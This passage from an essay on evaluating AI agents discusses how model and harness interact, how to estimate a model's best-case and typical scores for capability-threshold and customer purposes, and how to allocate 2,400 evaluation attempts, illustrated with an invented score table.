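They therefore also ask for a small crossed grid, with at least two models in two harnesses that differ in some way likely to matter. The tasks, their order, the environment, the grading, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same. In the invented table, models A and C in the minimal harness and P give an interaction of

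(66 − 48) − (52 − 60) = 26 points

so switching to P helps C by 26 points more than it helps A. But B and D both gain exactly 4 points from the same switch, so a grid with those two models would show no interaction at all. A two-by-two grid can show that an interaction exists, but not that other models are free of it. It is also noisy. With 100 tasks and models that solve about half of them, Wang's rule of thumb implies a standard error of about 7 points for the interaction, if the errors in the two differences are independent.

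Disclosure also can't prevent a developer from trying many harnesses and publishing an accurate card for the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop this. Their card has no field for how many versions a developer tried, or for the model and tasks used to tune the harness. Adding these fields would help, although outsiders could rarely check the answers. Companies that keep their prompts secret may also refuse to fill in parts of the card.

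### Is it artificial to separate them?

Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone comparing models needs to know what the model contributes. For deployment, they accept the objection that dividing credit between model and harness is artificial, because people only ever use the two together.

Separating the model's effect from the harness's is also useful in practice, because people often change one and keep the other. A company with its own harness may want to know which model to use in it, and a ranking of finished products doesn't show that. In the invented table, a company that uses harness P should choose model C, even though C's own product ranks last. Someone testing a new training method also has to avoid mistaking a better harness for a better model.

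The objection is partly right, because a model has no agent score without a harness. Its main effect is therefore always an average over particular harnesses. B's 59 in the invented table isn't the score of anything a customer could buy, but it is a useful prediction for a harness similar to the three in the grid. It is much less useful for a very different one.

### The most a model can do and what it usually does

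Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what someone can do at their best, from typical performance, what they do day to day. Agent tests need the same distinction because the right harness depends on which one a test is meant to measure.

A test for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, should measure the model's highest score across harnesses. A failure in one harness doesn't show that the model is incapable, since an attacker can choose another. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores above 62% in the invented table. All four models stay below that threshold in the minimal harness, but C and D exceed it in their best harnesses. Testing products as sold would identify D but miss C, which scores only 51% in Q. Anyone with direct access to C could run it in P and get 66%.

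Evaluators should therefore try several strong harnesses, tune them for the model and report the best result. That result is a lower limit on the model's ability, because a better harness may exist. To avoid mistaking luck for ability, evaluators can choose the harness using one set of tasks and measure the score on another, as Yao and colleagues did.

Comparing a model to a threshold also requires accurate scores, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that scores are less reliable than rankings. A harness that lowers every model's score by 10 points can put a dangerous model below the threshold.

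To estimate a model's score in typical use, evaluators should run it in the harness most people use, with that harness's normal settings. If several harnesses are popular, evaluators can average the model's scores, weighted by each harness's share of users. If 80% of C's users ran it in Q and 20% in P, its typical score would be 0.8 × 51% + 0.2 × 66% = 54%.

How refusals are scored should also depend on the purpose of the test. Artificial Analysis includes security tasks in its index of coding agents and gives zero to an attempt that ends in a refusal. That is reasonable when the scores are for customers, because a refusal leaves their work undone. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same rule could make a capable model look harmless.

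### How to spend 2,400 attempts

An evaluation of 2,400 attempts, each by one agent at one task, would cost roughly $290 at the average price in Zhang and colleagues' experiment (about $0.12 per attempt). At HAL's average of about $1.84, it would cost about $4,400.

New tasks are usually a better use of attempts than repeats. Let D be the data noise and P the prediction noise in a comparison of two models, both as variances for a single task. With T tasks and r attempts at each, the variance of the comparison is

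(D + P/r) / T = (rD + P) / N

where N = T × r is the number of attempts per model. For a fixed N, this is smallest when r = 1. Repeats are still worthwhile when there are too few tasks, or when the evaluator wants to measure how consistent an agent is. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. For two models that solve about half the tasks, the standard error of the difference is then between 3.6 and 6.2 points, depending on how much of the noise comes from the choice of tasks.

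The best division of the 2,400 attempts depends on the claim:

| Claim | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is best in one harness | 4 | 1 | 600 | 1 |
| Which order holds across harnesses | 4 | 5 | 100 | 1, and a second on 20 of the tasks |
| How high each model can score | 4 | 3, then the best one | 100, then 300 new ones | 1 |
| Whether one model can do a dangerous task at all | 1 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
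| Which product is best | 4 | Each product's own | 200 | 3 |

A ranking of models is more likely to hold across harnesses when the test uses more of them. For 600 attempts per model on one benchmark, the reliability formula and pooled estimates in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* give a ranking reliability of about 0.67 with one harness, 0.80 with two, 0.85 with three and 0.91 with six. These figures are rough because the estimates are uncertain, and they ignore the work of connecting each harness properly. Five harnesses with 100 tasks each would reach about 0.90 and leave 400 attempts for reruns, which help distinguish the interaction between model and harness from noise.

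To find out how high each model can score, the evaluator uses half the attempts to choose a harness and the other half to measure the model's score with that harness on new tasks. With 100 tasks per model-harness pair, the first stage will sometimes pick the second-best harness, but mostly when the top two are close, so the mistake usually lowers the score only slightly. The final score has a standard error of up to 2.9 points.

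Repeats matter more in the safety test because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, a single attempt will usually fail, but eight attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

The evaluator should publish every cell's score with an interval, so that readers can answer questions the evaluator didn't ask. A reader can work out all four rankings from the twelve scores in the invented table, but not from B's average of 59. The intervals should reflect both the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation. The evaluator should also publish the result for each task, in case some tasks turn out to be faulty.

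For a grid, the evaluator should also report the size of the interaction next to the noise measured in the reruns, and the number of ranking reversals, with the score gaps behind them. The results for each cell should include tokens and cost. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching from the minimal harness to the full one raised the scores of both GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, but it cut GPT-5.4's cost by a third, from $34.19 to $23.05, and increased GLM-5.1's by 71%, from $12.54 to $21.39.
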